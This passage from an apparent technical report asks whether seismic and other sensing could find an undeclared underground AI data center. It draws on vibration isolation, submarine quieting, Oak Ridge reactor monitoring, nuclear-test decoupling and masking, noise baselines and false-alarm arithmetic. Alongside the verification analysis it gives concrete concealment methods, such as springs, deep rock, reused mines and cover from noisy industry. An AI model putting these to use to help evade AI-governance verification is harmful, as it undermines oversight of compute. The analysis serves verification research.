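| 2.7 Hz (slow fan) | 141% | 141% | 140% |
| 5 Hz (natural frequency) | no limit | 2,500% | 510% |
| 25 Hz (motor shaft) | 4.2% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| 250 Hz (ten blades) | 0.04% | 0.09% | 0.4% |

Heavier damping reduces isolation by only 3 dB at the shaft speed but by 20 dB at the blade-passing frequency. Another reason the last row is optimistic is that at high frequencies a steel coil vibrates along its own length and transmits vibration, a weakness the older manual also warns about. But rock absorbs high frequencies well, so this matters little to a concealer with a deep site.

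A flexible floor acts as a second spring and makes the machine's isolation worse than the formula predicts. According to a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers manual, a concrete slab can sag by 0.6 to 1.3 centimetres under load, about as much as the 5 Hz mount does. Under the manual, engineers can apply the formula directly only when the machine stands on a large expanse of bedrock. A cavern floor is bedrock, so a concealer could get closer to the predicted isolation than most builders do.

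Vibration can also bypass the springs through the pipes, ducts and cables that connect the machine to the walls. If these carry 1% of the machine's force, the total reduction cannot exceed 40 dB, however soft the springs are. Flexible connectors reduce this vibration, but the water inside a pipe still carries the pump's pressure pulses past the connectors.

Noise in the hall also reaches the rock through the air, and springs under the machines don't reduce it. If the example site has a steady sound level of 90 dB, which is plausible for a hall full of air-cooled servers, about 7 watts of sound strike the floor, walls and ceiling. Nearly all of it bounces back, because air and rock differ so much in density and stiffness. Only about 0.02%, or 1.5 milliwatts, enters the rock, which is still more than the milliwatt in the earlier example. This comparison overstates the risk to the concealer,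 because server noise spreads over many frequencies and most of it is too high-pitched to travel far through rock. A single low tone would carry only a small part of the 1.5 milliwatts.

### Liquid cooling

A growing share of AI chips have liquid cooling, in which pumps rather than fans carry heat away from the chips by pushing coolant through metal plates attached to them. Removing 100 MW of heat with a temperature rise of 10 degrees takes about 8,000 cubic metres of air a second, or 2.4 cubic metres of water. At plausible pressures (500 pascals for the air and 3 bar for the water), moving the air takes about 4 MW and moving the water about 0.7 MW. If fans and pumps turn the same share of that power into vibration, switching to liquid cooling cuts the vibration amplitude by a bit more than half, or about 8 dB. The equal share is an assumption, and a poorly balanced pump could easily reverse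 the result.

Most of the fans that liquid cooling eliminates are small ones inside the servers, which matter least to a distant geophone. A server fan with five blades turning 9,000 times a minute has a blade-passing frequency of 750 Hz, and 500 metres of fairly good rock absorbs about 98% of the amplitude at that frequency. Removing the big, slow fans that push air through the halls makes more difference. Liquid-cooled chips also tolerate warmer water, so a site in a cool climate may not need compressors.

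Liquid cooling makes the hall much quieter, so less vibration reaches the rock through the air, a path that springs do not affect. The pumps and transformers remain, as do any fans that blow the heat away outdoors, where their sound reaches the open air directly.

### What submarine builders achieved

Navies have worked on the same problem since the 1950s. A nuclear submarine has tens of megawatts of turbines, gears and pumps inside a steel hull, which readily passes vibration into the water. In the American Thresher class, which entered service in 1961, the builders put the main machinery on a raft, a platform on flexible mounts. When the machines also have their own mounts on the raft, the force transmitted at high frequencies falls with the fourth power of frequency instead of the square.

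Other submarine designs removed the source of the noise. USS Narwhal, commissioned in 1969, had a reactor that could circulate its coolant without the main pumps when the submarine was moving slowly. USS Glenard P. Lipscomb, commissioned in 1974, used electric drive to avoid noisy reduction gears. It was heavier and slower than comparable boats, and the US Navy built only one.

Submarines' actual noise levels are secret, but public estimates suggest that they fell by 30 to 40 dB between the first nuclear boats and those of the early 1990s, or about 1 dB a year. Some of that reduction came from better propellers, so it doesn't apply to data centers. The quieting was expensive. The US Navy designed its Seawolf class largely around quietness, and each boat cost roughly $3 billion, though that price also covered speed, depth and weapons. The navy bought three of the 29 it had planned.

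Vibration isolation also needs maintenance. If a pipe, bolt or forgotten tool touches both sides of a mount, vibration passes straight through that object. Submariners call this a sound short, and navies repeatedly measure their submarines' noise on instrumented ranges to catch it. The operator of a hidden data center would similarly have to keep checking the facility throughout its operation.

A data center would be easier to quieten than a submarine in some respects, because it has no weight limit and its floor is rock instead of a flexible hull. But it cannot move away, so a verifier who suspects a hillside can keep sensors there for months. The skills needed to quieten machinery are not rare among states likely to hide a data center. Six states operate nuclear submarines, including the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are.

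### The Oak Ridge experiments

The best measurements of comparable machinery come from the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. This research reactor produces 85 MW of heat, close to the output of the example site, and removes it with a cooling tower that has four fans and three large pumps. It runs for about three weeks between shutdowns. The US nuclear security agency paid for several of the studies to find out whether sensors outside a reactor could show how it was operating.

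The first detailed account, *The Local Seismoacoustic Wavefield of a Research Nuclear Reactor*, reports 60 days of recordings from a single station inside the facility's fence. Vibration and sound rose and fell with the reactor's power. A 21.4 Hz tone and a series of its harmonics appeared in the ground and the air when the reactor reached 90% of full power.

Cárdenas, Takazawa and colleagues (2023), in *An Assessment of Persistent Acoustic Monitoring of a Nuclear Reactor*, placed smartphones in weatherproof boxes 69, 101 and 914 metres from the reactor's cooling tower and recorded four operating cycles. During one cycle, the sound dipped at almost the same moment that the operators logged a tripped fan. After another shutdown, the sound continued at full strength for about ten minutes. At 914 metres, the total sound level tracked the reactor's power poorly, but the cooling tower's 21.4 Hz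 tone and its multiples tracked it much better. The sound travelled through open air, so the result provides little evidence about detecting a machine under rock.

A later study trained machine-learning models to classify the reactor's state, using a year of recordings from one station about 50 metres away and a record of what the reactor was doing at the time. The models could tell on from off with 98% accuracy, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Nuclear Reactor Power Levels Can Be Monitored Using Seismic, Acoustic Data* (2022). They were right only about 66% of the time when they had to recognise a start-up or shutdown or estimate the power level. The preprint, *Monitoring Operational States of a Nuclear Reactor Using Seismo-Acoustic Signatures*, adds that ground vibration contributed more to the results than sound did. The team also noticed a noisy pump that ran while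 the reactor was off. Its signal disappeared when the operators replaced the pump, so ordinary maintenance can remove a signature that an analyst relies on.

Chai, Maceira and Marcillo's *Seismo-acoustic Characteristics of HFIR Cooling Tower Fans and Pumps* (2021) describes tests to identify which machine produced which signal. Operators ran the fans at set speeds and the pumps one at a time. For the last tests, the researchers placed 24 temporary seismic sensors around the tower, the farthest about 120 metres away. Every sensor detected all four fans and all three tower pumps. When two fans ran together, their combined spectrum was roughly the sum of their individual spectra.

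The fans produced sharp tones, although the same fan at the same speed gave partly different tones at different sensors. One fan at 80% speed produced eleven clear tones in the air, nine of them multiples of about 17 Hz, its probable blade-passing frequency. Only three showed up in the ground. One of those, at 23.6 Hz, would fit the motor's shaft speed. The pumps produced mostly a broad band of vibration between 5 and 50 Hz, with no sharp tones. If pumps in a liquid-cooled data center behave the same way, a verifier would find them harder to detect than the fans they replace, because averaging helps most when the signal is at one frequency.

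Chai and colleagues also ran two pumps inside the reactor's main building, and none of the 24 sensors detected either one, even at distances where the outdoor pumps were obvious. The indoor pumps, which cooled the reactor pool, may have been smaller, or the building's foundations may have held back their vibration. A data center's pumps would also be indoors.

The team had moderate success locating one pump. They used the signal strength at each sensor to narrow its position to a half-ring 5 metres wide and about 15 metres from the nearest sensor, and the pump was inside that half-ring. That accuracy depended on having a sensor almost next to the pump.

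In *Analysis of Seismoacoustic Data for the Operational Status of Two Nuclear Reactors*, Chai, Marcillo and Maceira (2023) tested the approach at a second reactor, the 105 MW Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, where Oak Ridge staff had set up six stations near the cooling tower. Their method sorts recordings into two groups without labelled examples, and they used the same settings at both reactors. At the Idaho station they describe most fully, it correctly identified 96.7% of the recordings made with the reactor on and 98.7% of those made with it off. The method failed at another station because of local noise.

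The method worked at both sites, but the reactors changed the vibration in different ways. At Oak Ridge, the ground shook more when the reactor was running. At the Idaho station, it shook less between 5 and 50 Hz, and more only at some higher frequencies. An analyst who had learned at Oak Ridge that more vibration meant "on" would have mistaken on for off at Idaho. Chai and colleagues also needed recordings from at least one complete cycle, with the reactor both on and off. Reactors go through a cycle every few weeks, but a data center may run for years without stopping, so a verifier might never record the quiet state. Changes in computing load might serve instead, but the Oak Ridge work did not test anything similar.

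Other researchers used optical fibre. Ray, Ramirez and Poska (2019), in *Monitoring of Industrial Facilities With Telecom Fiber Optics*, reported that the existing telecom cables at the Oak Ridge reactor and a neighbouring processing plant picked up distinct pieces of equipment, indoors and outdoors. Willis, Ray and colleagues (2019), in *Comprehensive Monitoring of Reactor Operations with Fiber Optics*, found the reactor's cables useful for noticing occasional crane and transport work. But fibre reacts more to its surroundings than ordinary sensors do, and it mixes ground vibration with sound in unknown proportions, as Parikh, Flynn and colleagues (2019) point out in *Monitoring a Nuclear Research Reactor with Traditional and Non-Traditional Vibration Measurements*.

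More recent work in Hamburg covered longer distances. In *Distributed Acoustic Fiber Sensing for Research Campuses and Large Scientific Infrastructures*, Bölt, Cristiano and colleagues (2025) recorded natural vibration, traffic and machinery on more than 12 kilometres of fibre. *Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Environmental Monitoring, and Newtonian Noise Mitigation* (2025) describes a fibre on a rack in the tunnel of the European XFEL, an underground X-ray laser. The fibre picked up the ventilation fans as steady, narrow tones that started and stopped as the fans switched on and off. Of these experiments, this one most resembles an underground data center, but the cable was inside the same facility as the fans.

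None of these experiments tested a hidden site. At the two reactors, the machines that showed up clearly were on the surface, nobody had tried to quieten them for concealment, and the seismic sensors were mostly within about 120 metres. Surface machines are also easier to detect than buried ones. When a machine pushes up and down on open ground, about two thirds of its vibration energy goes into surface waves, which spread along the ground and weaken more slowly with distance than waves from a deep source. The 98% figure therefore shows that cooling machinery has a recognisable signature close up, but it is not a detection rate for vibration-isolated machines under 500 metres of rock.

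### Decoupling in nuclear tests

In 1959, while governments were negotiating a test ban, the American physicist Albert Latter and colleagues argued that a state could hide an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, a method known as decoupling. If rock surrounds the bomb tightly, the blast crushes a wide region of rock, which pushes outwards and sends out strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays below the rock's strength, so the walls flex and spring back, and the waves are much weaker.

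An early calculation in *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* put the reduction in seismic waves at about 300 times, but it compared an explosion in a salt cavity with one packed into a different rock. For salt alone, the theory predicted 130 times. The United States tested this in the Cowboy series, firing chemical explosives in a Louisiana salt mine. Eight charges were in two spherical chambers and nine were packed tightly in salt, in sizes from 20 pounds to a ton. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Underground Cavities* reports a reduction of more than 100 times when the average chamber pressure stayed below about a fifth of the overburden pressure. *Particle Motions Near Explosions in Halite* (Murphey, 1960) used measurements from close to the charges to estimate a reduction of 40 to 100 times far away.

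On 22 October 1964 the United States fired Salmon, a nuclear bomb of about 5 kilotons, 830 metres down in the Tatum salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. The explosion left a cavity about 34 metres across, and on 3 December 1966 a second bomb, Sterling, of about 0.4 kilotons, was fired inside it. *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (Borcherdt, Healy and colleagues, 1967) describes how survey teams compared Sterling's signal with Salmon's and with that of a two-ton chemical charge nearby. After allowing for the difference in size, seismologists estimated that the cavity reduced the signal by a factor of about 70. The Soviet Union fired a similar pair in a salt dome at Azgir in 1971 and 1976, according to *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt*.

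The cavity around the Sterling nuclear test reduced its seismic signal by a factor of 70, or 37 dB, by keeping the explosion from crushing the rock. That reduction doesn't apply to a data center in a cavern, because a pump never crushes rock. Even if the pump is bolted straight onto the floor, its force is small enough for the floor to flex and spring back. A bigger hall wouldn't help either. Even for explosions, enlarging the cavity stops reducing the signal once the walls no longer break, because doubling the volume halves the pressure but lets it act on a larger cavity, and the two effects cancel. The pump also stands on the rock, whereas only hot gas connected the Sterling explosion to the cavity walls.

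Recording time makes an equally large difference. A monitoring station has only seconds to detect the signal from an explosion, but a data center vibrates continuously, so the station can combine many recordings. Combining a month of 100-second recordings gains about 22 dB on top of the 20 dB from averaging within each one, for a total of 42 dB, which is enough to cancel a 70-fold reduction. The same month would recover 22 of the 28 dB that the 5 Hz springs removed.

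This works only if the background is stable and the tone stays within about a hundredth of a hertz. The tone of the Oak Ridge fans varied more than that. Cárdenas and colleagues measured it at 21.14 to 21.40 Hz in different cycles, and cite earlier work in which it dropped to 18 Hz as the air temperature changed. Transformer hum also drifts, but it is always at exactly twice the grid frequency, so a verifier can record the grid frequency from any wall socket on the same grid and correct for the drift.

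## Hiding among noisy industry

Noisy industry nearby can help conceal a data center in two ways. Its machines shake the ground, which can raise the background noise at the verifier's sensors above the data center's own vibration. It also provides an innocent explanation for whatever the verifier does detect, because a factory's pumps and fans produce much the same tones as a data center's. With enough time and sensors, a verifier can overcome most of the extra noise. The innocent explanation is harder to rule out, because better sensors only show that machinery is running, which the concealer does not deny.

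### How noisy the ground is

Seismologists compare sites against two reference curves that Jon Peterson published in 1993. These curves, the low-noise and high-noise models, mark the quiet and noisy ends of what stations around the world record, and are 76 dB apart at 10 Hz. Wolin and McNamara (2020), in *Establishing high-frequency noise baselines to 100 Hz*, found that only 0.1% of spectra from a global network of permanent stations match the low-noise model.

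Human activity causes most of the noise above about 5 Hz, according to *Environmental noise challenges for the Einstein Telescope* (Di Giovanni, 2026). The telescope is a planned underground gravitational-wave detector that needs an exceptionally quiet site, so physicists have measured the candidate sites closely. At a depth of about 250 metres, the Sardinian site is almost as quiet as the low-noise model. The site where Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands meet is up to ten times noisier between 2 and 10 Hz.

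Even that site is quiet compared with the surface above it. D'Onofrio, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *First results from a borehole network for the seismic characterization*, analysed seven months of recordings from four boreholes there, with sensors 250 to 320 metres down. At two of them, the background at the surface was 20 to 30 dB higher than in the borehole. The table gives these levels as ground velocity at 10 Hz and on the decibel scale of the earlier examples. (The borehole row takes the lowest level above 1 Hz and assumes that it also applies at 10 Hz.)

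| Background in one hertz of bandwidth | Ground velocity | Relative to 1 µm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Global low-noise model | 0.06 nm/s | −84 dB |
| Boreholes at the border site | 0.5 nm/s | −66 dB |
| Surface above the boreholes | 5 to 16 nm/s | −46 to −36 dB |
| Global high-noise model | 420 nm/s | −8 dB |

Happer and colleagues' range for background noise, −80 to −40 dB, therefore reaches only about the level of populated countryside. Places full of machinery can be much noisier. *Terrestrial Gravity Fluctuations* (2015) reports that noise measured inside a building at Virgo, a gravitational-wave detector in Italy, exceeded even the high-noise model between 1 and 3 Hz.

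Peterson's curves stop at 10 Hz, below the main tones of most motors and transformers. Wolin and McNamara extended them to 100 Hz, but mostly with data from temporary stations, and they caution that finding the true quiet limit at high frequencies requires better recordings. A verifier would therefore have to measure the background at each suspected site.

Much industrial noise, such as that from trains, lorries and blasting, is also intermittent, so it hides a continuously running machine only part of the time. One of the boreholes at the border site is about 60 metres from a busy railway. When a train passed one night, vibration between 3 and 15 Hz rose 30 to 50 dB above the background at the four borehole sensors. Trains and other disturbances took up only 7.5% of the time at the railway borehole, and in half of all two-hour blocks the longest undisturbed stretch lasted at least 39 minutes.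 During these stretches, the railway borehole was no noisier than the other three.

Nights are also quieter, by 5 to 8 dB compared with midday in measurements by D'Onofrio and colleagues. *Silence measurements and measures for ET* (2018) reports that night-time noise 404 metres down in a Hungarian mine came close to the low-noise model. When the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR was choosing a site for a listening station, it found a noise peak that disappeared at night and attributed it to traffic. NORSAR (1983) also reported that logging and other work within 5 kilometres sometimes raised noise at frequencies above 5 to 10 Hz. Neighbouring industry therefore has to run around the clock to mask a data center reliably.

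### What longer recordings and more sensors recover

As in the earlier 100-second example, a recording of T seconds narrows the band around a steady tone to 1/T hertz. Compared with a one-second recording, this raises the signal-to-noise ratio by

10 × log₁₀(T) dB

Recording for 1,000 seconds narrows the band to 0.001 Hz and cuts the competing noise power by 30 dB.

Extra sensors help in a similar way. If an analyst shifts the recordings in time to align the tone and then adds them, the tone's amplitude grows with the number of sensors, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. A hundred sensors can improve the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 20 dB. In practice, NORSAR (2005) found that the combined output of some of its seismic arrays was below the low-noise model at certain frequencies.

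The one-milliwatt machine 500 metres below the surface moves the ground above it at about 10 nanometres per second, or −40 dB. If neighbouring industry raises the background to −10 dB in one hertz, close to the high-noise model, the machine's tone is 30 dB below the noise in a one-second recording. A 1,000-second recording brings the tone level with the noise, and a hundred sensors put it 20 dB above. If springs under the machine removed 28 dB, the tone would be 8 dB below the noise again. Bringing it 10 dB above with the same hundred sensors would take about 17.5 hours of recording instead of 17 minutes.

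These gains assume a steady tone, which real machines don't produce. The power grid of continental Europe normally stays within 0.05 Hz of 50 Hz, so transformer hum can vary by 0.1 Hz either side of 100 Hz. If a tone drifts across 0.1 Hz, recording for longer than about 10 seconds doesn't narrow the useful band any further. The analyst can still average the power of a hundred 10-second recordings, but this adds only half the decibels that a steady tone would allow, so the total gain over 1,000 seconds is 20 dB instead of 30. Correcting for the grid's drift recovers the missing 10 dB, but it also sharpens the hum of every other transformer on that grid, so it doesn't help the analyst tell them apart.

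Motors are harder to correct for. Most industrial motors turn slightly slower than the speed set by the grid frequency, and this difference, called slip, grows with the load. For a motor with 2% slip at full load, a change of a tenth of its rated load moves a tone near 50 Hz by about 0.1 Hz. The verifier would have to track that drift from the recording itself, which is difficult when the tone is below the noise. Electronic drives, which many modern fans and pumps use, can change the speed by far more.

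The gain from extra sensors depends on how much noise they share. With M sensors and an average correlation ρ between the noise at any two of them, the gain in power is

M / (1 + (M − 1) × ρ)

For a hundred sensors, a noise correlation of 0.01 reduces the gain from 20 dB to 17 dB. A correlation of 0.1 reduces it to just under 10 dB, and adding more sensors could not raise it above 10 dB. *Impact of correlated seismic and correlated Newtonian noise on the Einstein Telescope* (2022) reports shared noise between geophones 400 metres apart, with a clear peak around 0.2 Hz caused by ocean waves. Natural noise at a data center's frequencies has much shorter wavelengths, so sensors that far apart should share less of it. A single large factory is worse, because the same machines shake every sensor in the array.

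Placing the sensor in a borehole avoids part of the problem. Machines on the surface send out mostly surface waves, whose amplitude at depth z falls as

e^(−2πfz/v)

where f is the frequency and v the wave speed. At 25 Hz and 2,500 metres per second, 100 metres of depth weakens them by about 55 dB. The measured reduction of 20 to 30 dB is smaller because underground noise consists mainly of body waves, which travel through the rock in all directions and hardly weaken with depth. Above 1 Hz, D'Onofrio and colleagues found almost no relation between the background at the surface and in the boreholes. A verifier could therefore not use a surface sensor to subtract noise from a borehole recording, but would benefit from combining the two.

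A surface factory therefore hides a data center poorly from a verifier who is allowed to drill. A working mine hides it better, because the mine's pumps and fans are also underground and send body waves through the same rock as the data center's.

### Separating one machine from another

Longer recordings reduce random noise but not a neighbour's steady tone, so the verifier has to work out which tone comes from which machine. Slip helps because it often gives machines on the same grid different tones. *Characterization of the Virgo Seismic Environment* (2011) lists pumps and chillers at 47.1, 48.8 and 48.9 Hz, another pump at 22.8 Hz and computer fans at 19.3 Hz. In a 1,000-second recording, the tones at 48.8 and 48.9 Hz would be a hundred frequency bands apart if both motors kept a steady speed.

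An array can also show the direction of a source, because a wave reaches the nearest sensors first. The smallest angle it can resolve, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the array. At 25 Hz the wavelength in hard rock is 200 metres, so an array a kilometre wide can distinguish sources about 11 degrees apart, or about 200 metres apart at a distance of a kilometre. This is enough to separate a hidden hall from a factory in the next valley, but not from a pump house directly above the hall.

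Polarisation, the direction in which the ground moves as a wave passes, can help with that case. Surface machines produce mostly Rayleigh waves, which move the ground in an ellipse that rolls backwards relative to the wave's travel. Marcillo and Maccarthy (2018), in *Detection and localization of low frequency industrial noise*, identified persistent Rayleigh waves in industrial noise across the United States and noted that such noise can travel several tens of kilometres. A machine 500 metres down produces mainly body waves, which reach the surface above it at a steep angle and shake the ground along or across their path. A steady tone that arrived steeply and lacked the Rayleigh pattern would suggest an underground source. At Oak Ridge, Chai and colleagues expected polarisation analysis to improve their estimate of a pump's location, but did not carry it out.

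The clearest way to trace vibration to a machine is to compare its timing with when the machine runs. At Virgo, one chiller switched on and off every 42 minutes and another every 21.5 minutes, so researchers could match vibration to machines by their schedules. *Overview of KAGRA* (2020) reports that physicists at KAGRA, an underground detector in Japan, traced a 17.2 Hz vibration to a fan unit because the vibration stopped when they turned the unit off. *Reducing the Virgo site infrastructure noise* (2026) describes a longer search, in which staff slowed fans and disconnected ducts to find out how the noise travelled. Closing the valves of some unused water pipes reduced the vibration of one hall's floor between 65 and 80 Hz.

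A verifier usually cannot switch off neighbouring factories and has to wait for them to stop. A strike, a public holiday or a power cut can shut down a factory while the data center keeps running, on backup power if necessary. Any tone that continues during the shutdown comes from something other than the factory. During the lockdowns of spring 2020, human-made seismic noise fell by as much as half at many stations around the world, and a verifier with sensors already in place could have recorded the noise that remained.

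This approach fails if the host industry never stops. Mines have to pump out water even when nobody is digging, and smelters and chemical plants run for months at a time. Maintenance can also change the signal, as it did at Oak Ridge. After work on pumps at Virgo, vibration at their rotation frequency fell by up to a factor of three.

The Oak Ridge studies show that signals from different operations are hard to separate even when the site's operators cooperate. Maceira and Marcillo (2018), in *Seismo-Acoustic Signatures of Operational Events at Industrial Facilities*, describe the signals within a few hundred metres of an industrial plant as several overlapping series of tones in broadband noise. A single station near the Oak Ridge reactor regularly picked up at least 19 different operations, according to *Seismically detecting nuclear reactor operations* (2021).

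During the fan tests, ground sensors also recorded events that matched nothing in the operators' log. Chai and colleagues found that the background was more complicated in the ground than in the air and included signals from unknown sources. When two fans were running, they could isolate the signal of one by subtracting the spectrum of the other, but only because they had recorded the other fan on its own. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says that its machine-learning method could tell reactor operations from other sources, such as the vibration of cooling-tower equipment, but that method was also trained on records of the reactor's activity. A verifier outside a suspected site would have neither a log nor recordings of single machines.

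### Why a detected tone proves little

A verifier who detects a steady 100 Hz tone from under a hillside learns that electrical equipment is running there. In their study of underwater data centers, Teague and colleagues conclude that a tone at 100 or 120 Hz identifies very little on its own, because all equipment on alternating current produces it. At sea, the tone could also come from ships' generators, offshore platforms or wind farms. They estimate that a seabed cluster of 150 to 200 MW would have a source level of 127 to 147 dB on the scale used for underwater sound, quieter than a single offshore wind turbine at about 156 dB.

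Teague and colleagues suggest three tests that could narrow down the source: the pattern of its higher harmonics, whether it stays in one place, and whether anyone has declared an installation there. The harmonics depend on each transformer's design and condition, and a data center can use the same models as a factory. Checking whether the source moves rules out ships but almost nothing on land. Checking for a declared installation is the most useful test on land, but a data center built under a declared factory would pass it.

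Unexplained tones are common, so finding one is not suspicious in itself. At the border site, D'Onofrio and colleagues found a persistent line near 3.125 Hz at all four boreholes but could not establish its source. Their candidates include rotating machinery, pumps and ventilation. The Hungarian study linked only about 20% of the noise peaks between 1 and 10 Hz to earthquakes, explosions or work in the mine. Scientists at the European XFEL in Hamburg initially didn't know the source of a 47.5 Hz hum that disturbed their experiments, although Bölt and colleagues could detect it along several hundred metres of the tunnel.

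Industrial tones are also numerous. Marcillo and MacCarthy (2020), in *Mapping seismic tonal noise in the contiguous United States*, searched a year of data from each of 1,732 temporary stations and found about 1.5 million tonal signals, or 869 per station. The noisiest tenth of stations each had more than 2,100. In the Seismological Society of America's *Mapping Industrial "Hum" in the U.S* (2019), Marcillo attributes the tones to big machines such as wind turbines, hydroelectric turbines and large pumping stations. Some of the most common frequencies, including those near 2.5, 3.3 and 5 Hz, equal 60 Hz divided by a whole number, which would fit large generators synchronized to the American grid.

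Electricity use doesn't reliably distinguish a data center either, because many other sites draw a large and nearly constant load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. That range is a 70% confidence interval and is probably too low, because the estimate missed many corporate and Chinese sites and predates much of the recent AI construction. It also excludes smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals, some of which use power just as steadily. With a 1 MW threshold, the number of data centers alone could be between 1,325 and 30,000.

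Among noisy industries, cryptocurrency mines most closely resemble data centers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and some reach 500 MW. Like a data center, a cryptocurrency mine has racks of hot chips, fans, transformers and a steady power supply. The main difference is the type of chip, which no geophone, gravimeter or infrared camera can identify from outside. If someone declares an AI site as a cryptocurrency mine, only an inspection or evidence about the chips could establish what it is.

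### Why most alarms would be false

With so many similar sites, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites where large machines run day and night, and two of them contain an undeclared data center. The verifier tests all 1,000 with a method that flags 98% of the real cases and 2% of the innocent ones. On average it flags 1.96 real data centers and 20 innocent sites. The probability that a flagged site is real is

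P = h × p / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

where h is the share of real cases that the test flags, f the share of innocent sites that it flags, and p the share of all sites that are real. With h = 0.98, f = 0.02 and p = 0.002, P is about 9%.

| Innocent sites flagged | Real data centers found | False alarms | Chance that a flagged site is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 2% | 2 | 20 | 9% |
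| 0.1% | 2 | 1 | 66% |

The 98% comes from the Oak Ridge test of whether a reactor was on or off. Telling a data center from a paper mill through several hundred metres of rock is much harder, so the first row may be closer to what a verifier would get. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on how often the method flags innocent sites, so raising h from 98% to 100% would hardly change the result.

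A permanent network would have the same problem. If software misclassified one in a thousand of the 1.5 million American tones as a data center, it would raise about 1,500 false alarms in a year, or four a day. The stations that recorded those tones were around 75 kilometres apart, and a network dense enough to detect a vibration-isolated pump would pick up many more tones from ordinary machines.

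A second test helps much more if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Suppose the verifier re-examines the 22 flagged sites with a method that recognises 90% of real data centers and wrongly flags 5% of other sites. About 1.8 real data centers and one false alarm would remain, raising the chance that a flagged site is real from 9% to 64%. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records for this reason. But a cryptocurrency mine would look suspicious in vibration, heat and electricity records, so using all three would do little more than using one to distinguish it from an AI site.

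Whether 20 false alarms are too many depends on what an alarm leads to. If the agreement allows the verifier to inspect 25 sites a year, inspectors using the 2% method would usually visit both hidden data centers. If every inspection needs political approval and evidence strong enough to accuse a government, a 9% chance that an alarm is correct is unlikely to be enough.

### Mine blasts as cover for nuclear tests

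Arms-control experts have already studied masking as a way for a state to hide a nuclear test behind a mine blast. Large mines regularly set off hundreds of tonnes of explosives. A nuclear device fired at the same moment would add its seismic waves to those of the blast, and the state could attribute the combined signal to mining. In *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), the US National Academies took only decoupling and mine masking seriously as methods of evasion.

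The review found that mine blasts provide poor cover for their size. Mines usually fire their charges in sequence, a short delay apart, to break rock more efficiently and shake the surroundings less. This produces weaker seismic waves than a single explosion with the same total energy. The Academies concluded that, unless the tester also used a decoupling cavity, such a blast could hide a nuclear explosion of at most 10% of its own yield, or 100 tons for a 1,000-ton blast. A mine could hide more by firing all its explosives at once, but mines do this so rarely that it would attract attention. To hide even a kiloton, a state would need both a cavity and a mine blast. In a 2012 review, the Academies judged mine masking less credible than before because monitoring had improved.

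The 10% limit applies to two short signals that arrive together, so it doesn't carry over to a data center's continuous tone. Blasting is also better suited to hiding a nuclear test, which needs cover for only seconds and can be timed by the concealer, than a data center, which needs cover all year and would be exposed for nearly all of it.

Identifying the source of a signal, however, is harder than it was for nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion and a mine blast release energy in different ways, so analysts can look for differences in the seismic waves. But a pump that cools chips and a pump that drains a mine may produce the same kind of waves.

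One partial remedy is to adapt a measure from the test-ban treaty, under which members are asked to voluntarily report single chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more so that analysts can learn what ordinary blasts in a region look like. An AI agreement could ask for similar information about large machines that run continuously, and for recordings of them made while inspectors are present. A tone from a place with no declared machine would then justify a closer look, as would a new tone from a factory whose declared equipment had not changed.

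## Using existing mines and bunkers instead of digging

Digging exposes a hidden site more than most later activity does. Using an existing mine or bunker avoids most of the digging. But the site still needs power, cooling, deliveries and staff, and a verifier can use the country's mine records as a list of places to check.

### What new digging leaves behind

Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so the example site's 100,000 cubic metres would become about 150,000. Moving it in a truck that holds 15 cubic metres (27 tonnes) would take 10,000 trips, or 27 a day for a year. If the rock were dumped in one place, it would form a cone about 115 metres across and 43 metres high. The heap would be nearly 40 pixels wide in the daily satellite images, with 3-metre pixels, that analysts now use to watch tunnelling in Iran.

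Digging a kilometre of access tunnel 6 metres wide and 8 metres high, the size of the entrances at one Iranian site, removes another 48,000 cubic metres of solid rock, almost half as much as digging the hall.

A heap of rock doesn't prove much on its own, because ordinary construction can produce far more rock. Sepp describes a water project near Boston that removed about 780,000 cubic metres of material to build 17 miles of tunnel and two storage chambers. He points out that nothing at the surface shows where such tunnels lead. From outside, the only evidence is the removed rock and any shafts that reach the surface.

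Digging is also loud. If each blast advanced the full face of the hall by 4 metres, the 500-metre hall would take 125 blasts, though crews would probably use more, smaller ones. Explosions like these first raised suspicion about the second Korean tunnel in 1973. A boring machine works faster. At the best rate Sepp gives for the Channel Tunnel, about 50 metres a day with a face 8.7 metres across, a machine could dig out the example site's volume in five weeks. No project keeps up its best rate, but the loudest period could still be over in months, before a verifier had any sensors nearby.

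Reusing a mine or bunker avoids nearly all of this, though the site still has to be refitted. If the equipment for a 100 MW data center weighs 10,000 tonnes, probably a high estimate, and arrives in 20-tonne loads, it would take 500 deliveries. A concrete floor 30 centimetres thick would take nearly 400 more. Heavy traffic would fall from more than 10,000 loads to fewer than 1,000, which an analyst could easily miss on a road that already carries lorries.

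### Gravity surveys over a known void

Gravity is expected to be slightly lower above an old mine, and filling the mine with servers hardly changes it. The 10,000 tonnes of equipment would replace less than 4% of the mass of rock missing from the example void. The table shows how much various changes would alter gravity directly above a compact void. Two surveys at the same marks, each as accurate as the Singapore team's, could measure a change to within about 15 microgal.

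| Change between two surveys | 100 m deep | 300 m deep |
|---|---|---|
| Digging the whole example void | −180 µGal | −20 µGal |
| Installing 10,000 tonnes of equipment | +7 µGal | +0.7 µGal |
| Enlarging an old mine by 10,000 m³ | −18 µGal | −2 µGal |
| Pumping 100,000 m³ of water out of a flooded mine | −67 µGal | −7 µGal |

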